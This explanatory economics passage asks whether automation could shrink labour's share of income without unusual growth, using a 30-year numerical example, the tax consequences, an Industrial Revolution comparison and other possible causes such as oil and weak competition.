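labour's share = total pay / output = pay per worker / output per worker

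Axios reports that output in the white-collar industries has kept growing while employment has shrunk, so output per worker has risen. This would reduce labour's share of income only if pay had risen more slowly, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had so far adjusted the number of young workers more than their base pay.

Labour's share could fall a lot without unusual growth. In the example below, it falls from 60% to 20% over 30 years while output grows at 2% a year.

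| | Start | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 181 |
| Total pay | 60 | 36 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 145 |

If total pay fell by 40% while the economy grew by 81%, the growth record would look normal, but most families could no longer live mainly from work. Governments would have to change too, because a 25% tax on pay would raise 15% of output at the start and only 5% at the end. Replacing the lost revenue would take a tax of about 12.5% on income from capital, and many more people would need state support.

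Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that during the Industrial Revolution, between 1760 and 1860, the weight of land in English production fell by almost half, while productivity grew only slowly. In a competitive economy, that weight is also land's share of income. The same proportional fall would take labour's share from 60% to about 32%. If this happened because machines were doing people's work, and it lasted, it would be reasonable to call it a new epoch even at 2% growth, because the scarce input and the organisation of work would both have changed.

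The cause matters because labour's share of income can fall for reasons other than automation. When a country discovers oil, most of the new income may go to the owners of the wells, and firms with little competition can raise prices without raising wages. In the United States, labour's share of business output fell by several percentage points after 2000, long before generative AI. It would be harder to attribute a fall to oil or weak competition if it occurred across many industries and countries and was steepest where machines had taken over the most work.

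A stable workers' share of income would not rule out an epoch either. Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas raised the possibility that people might shift their spending towards human services. Workers could then keep a large share of a much larger economy, and the change would show in growth and the mix of occupations instead.
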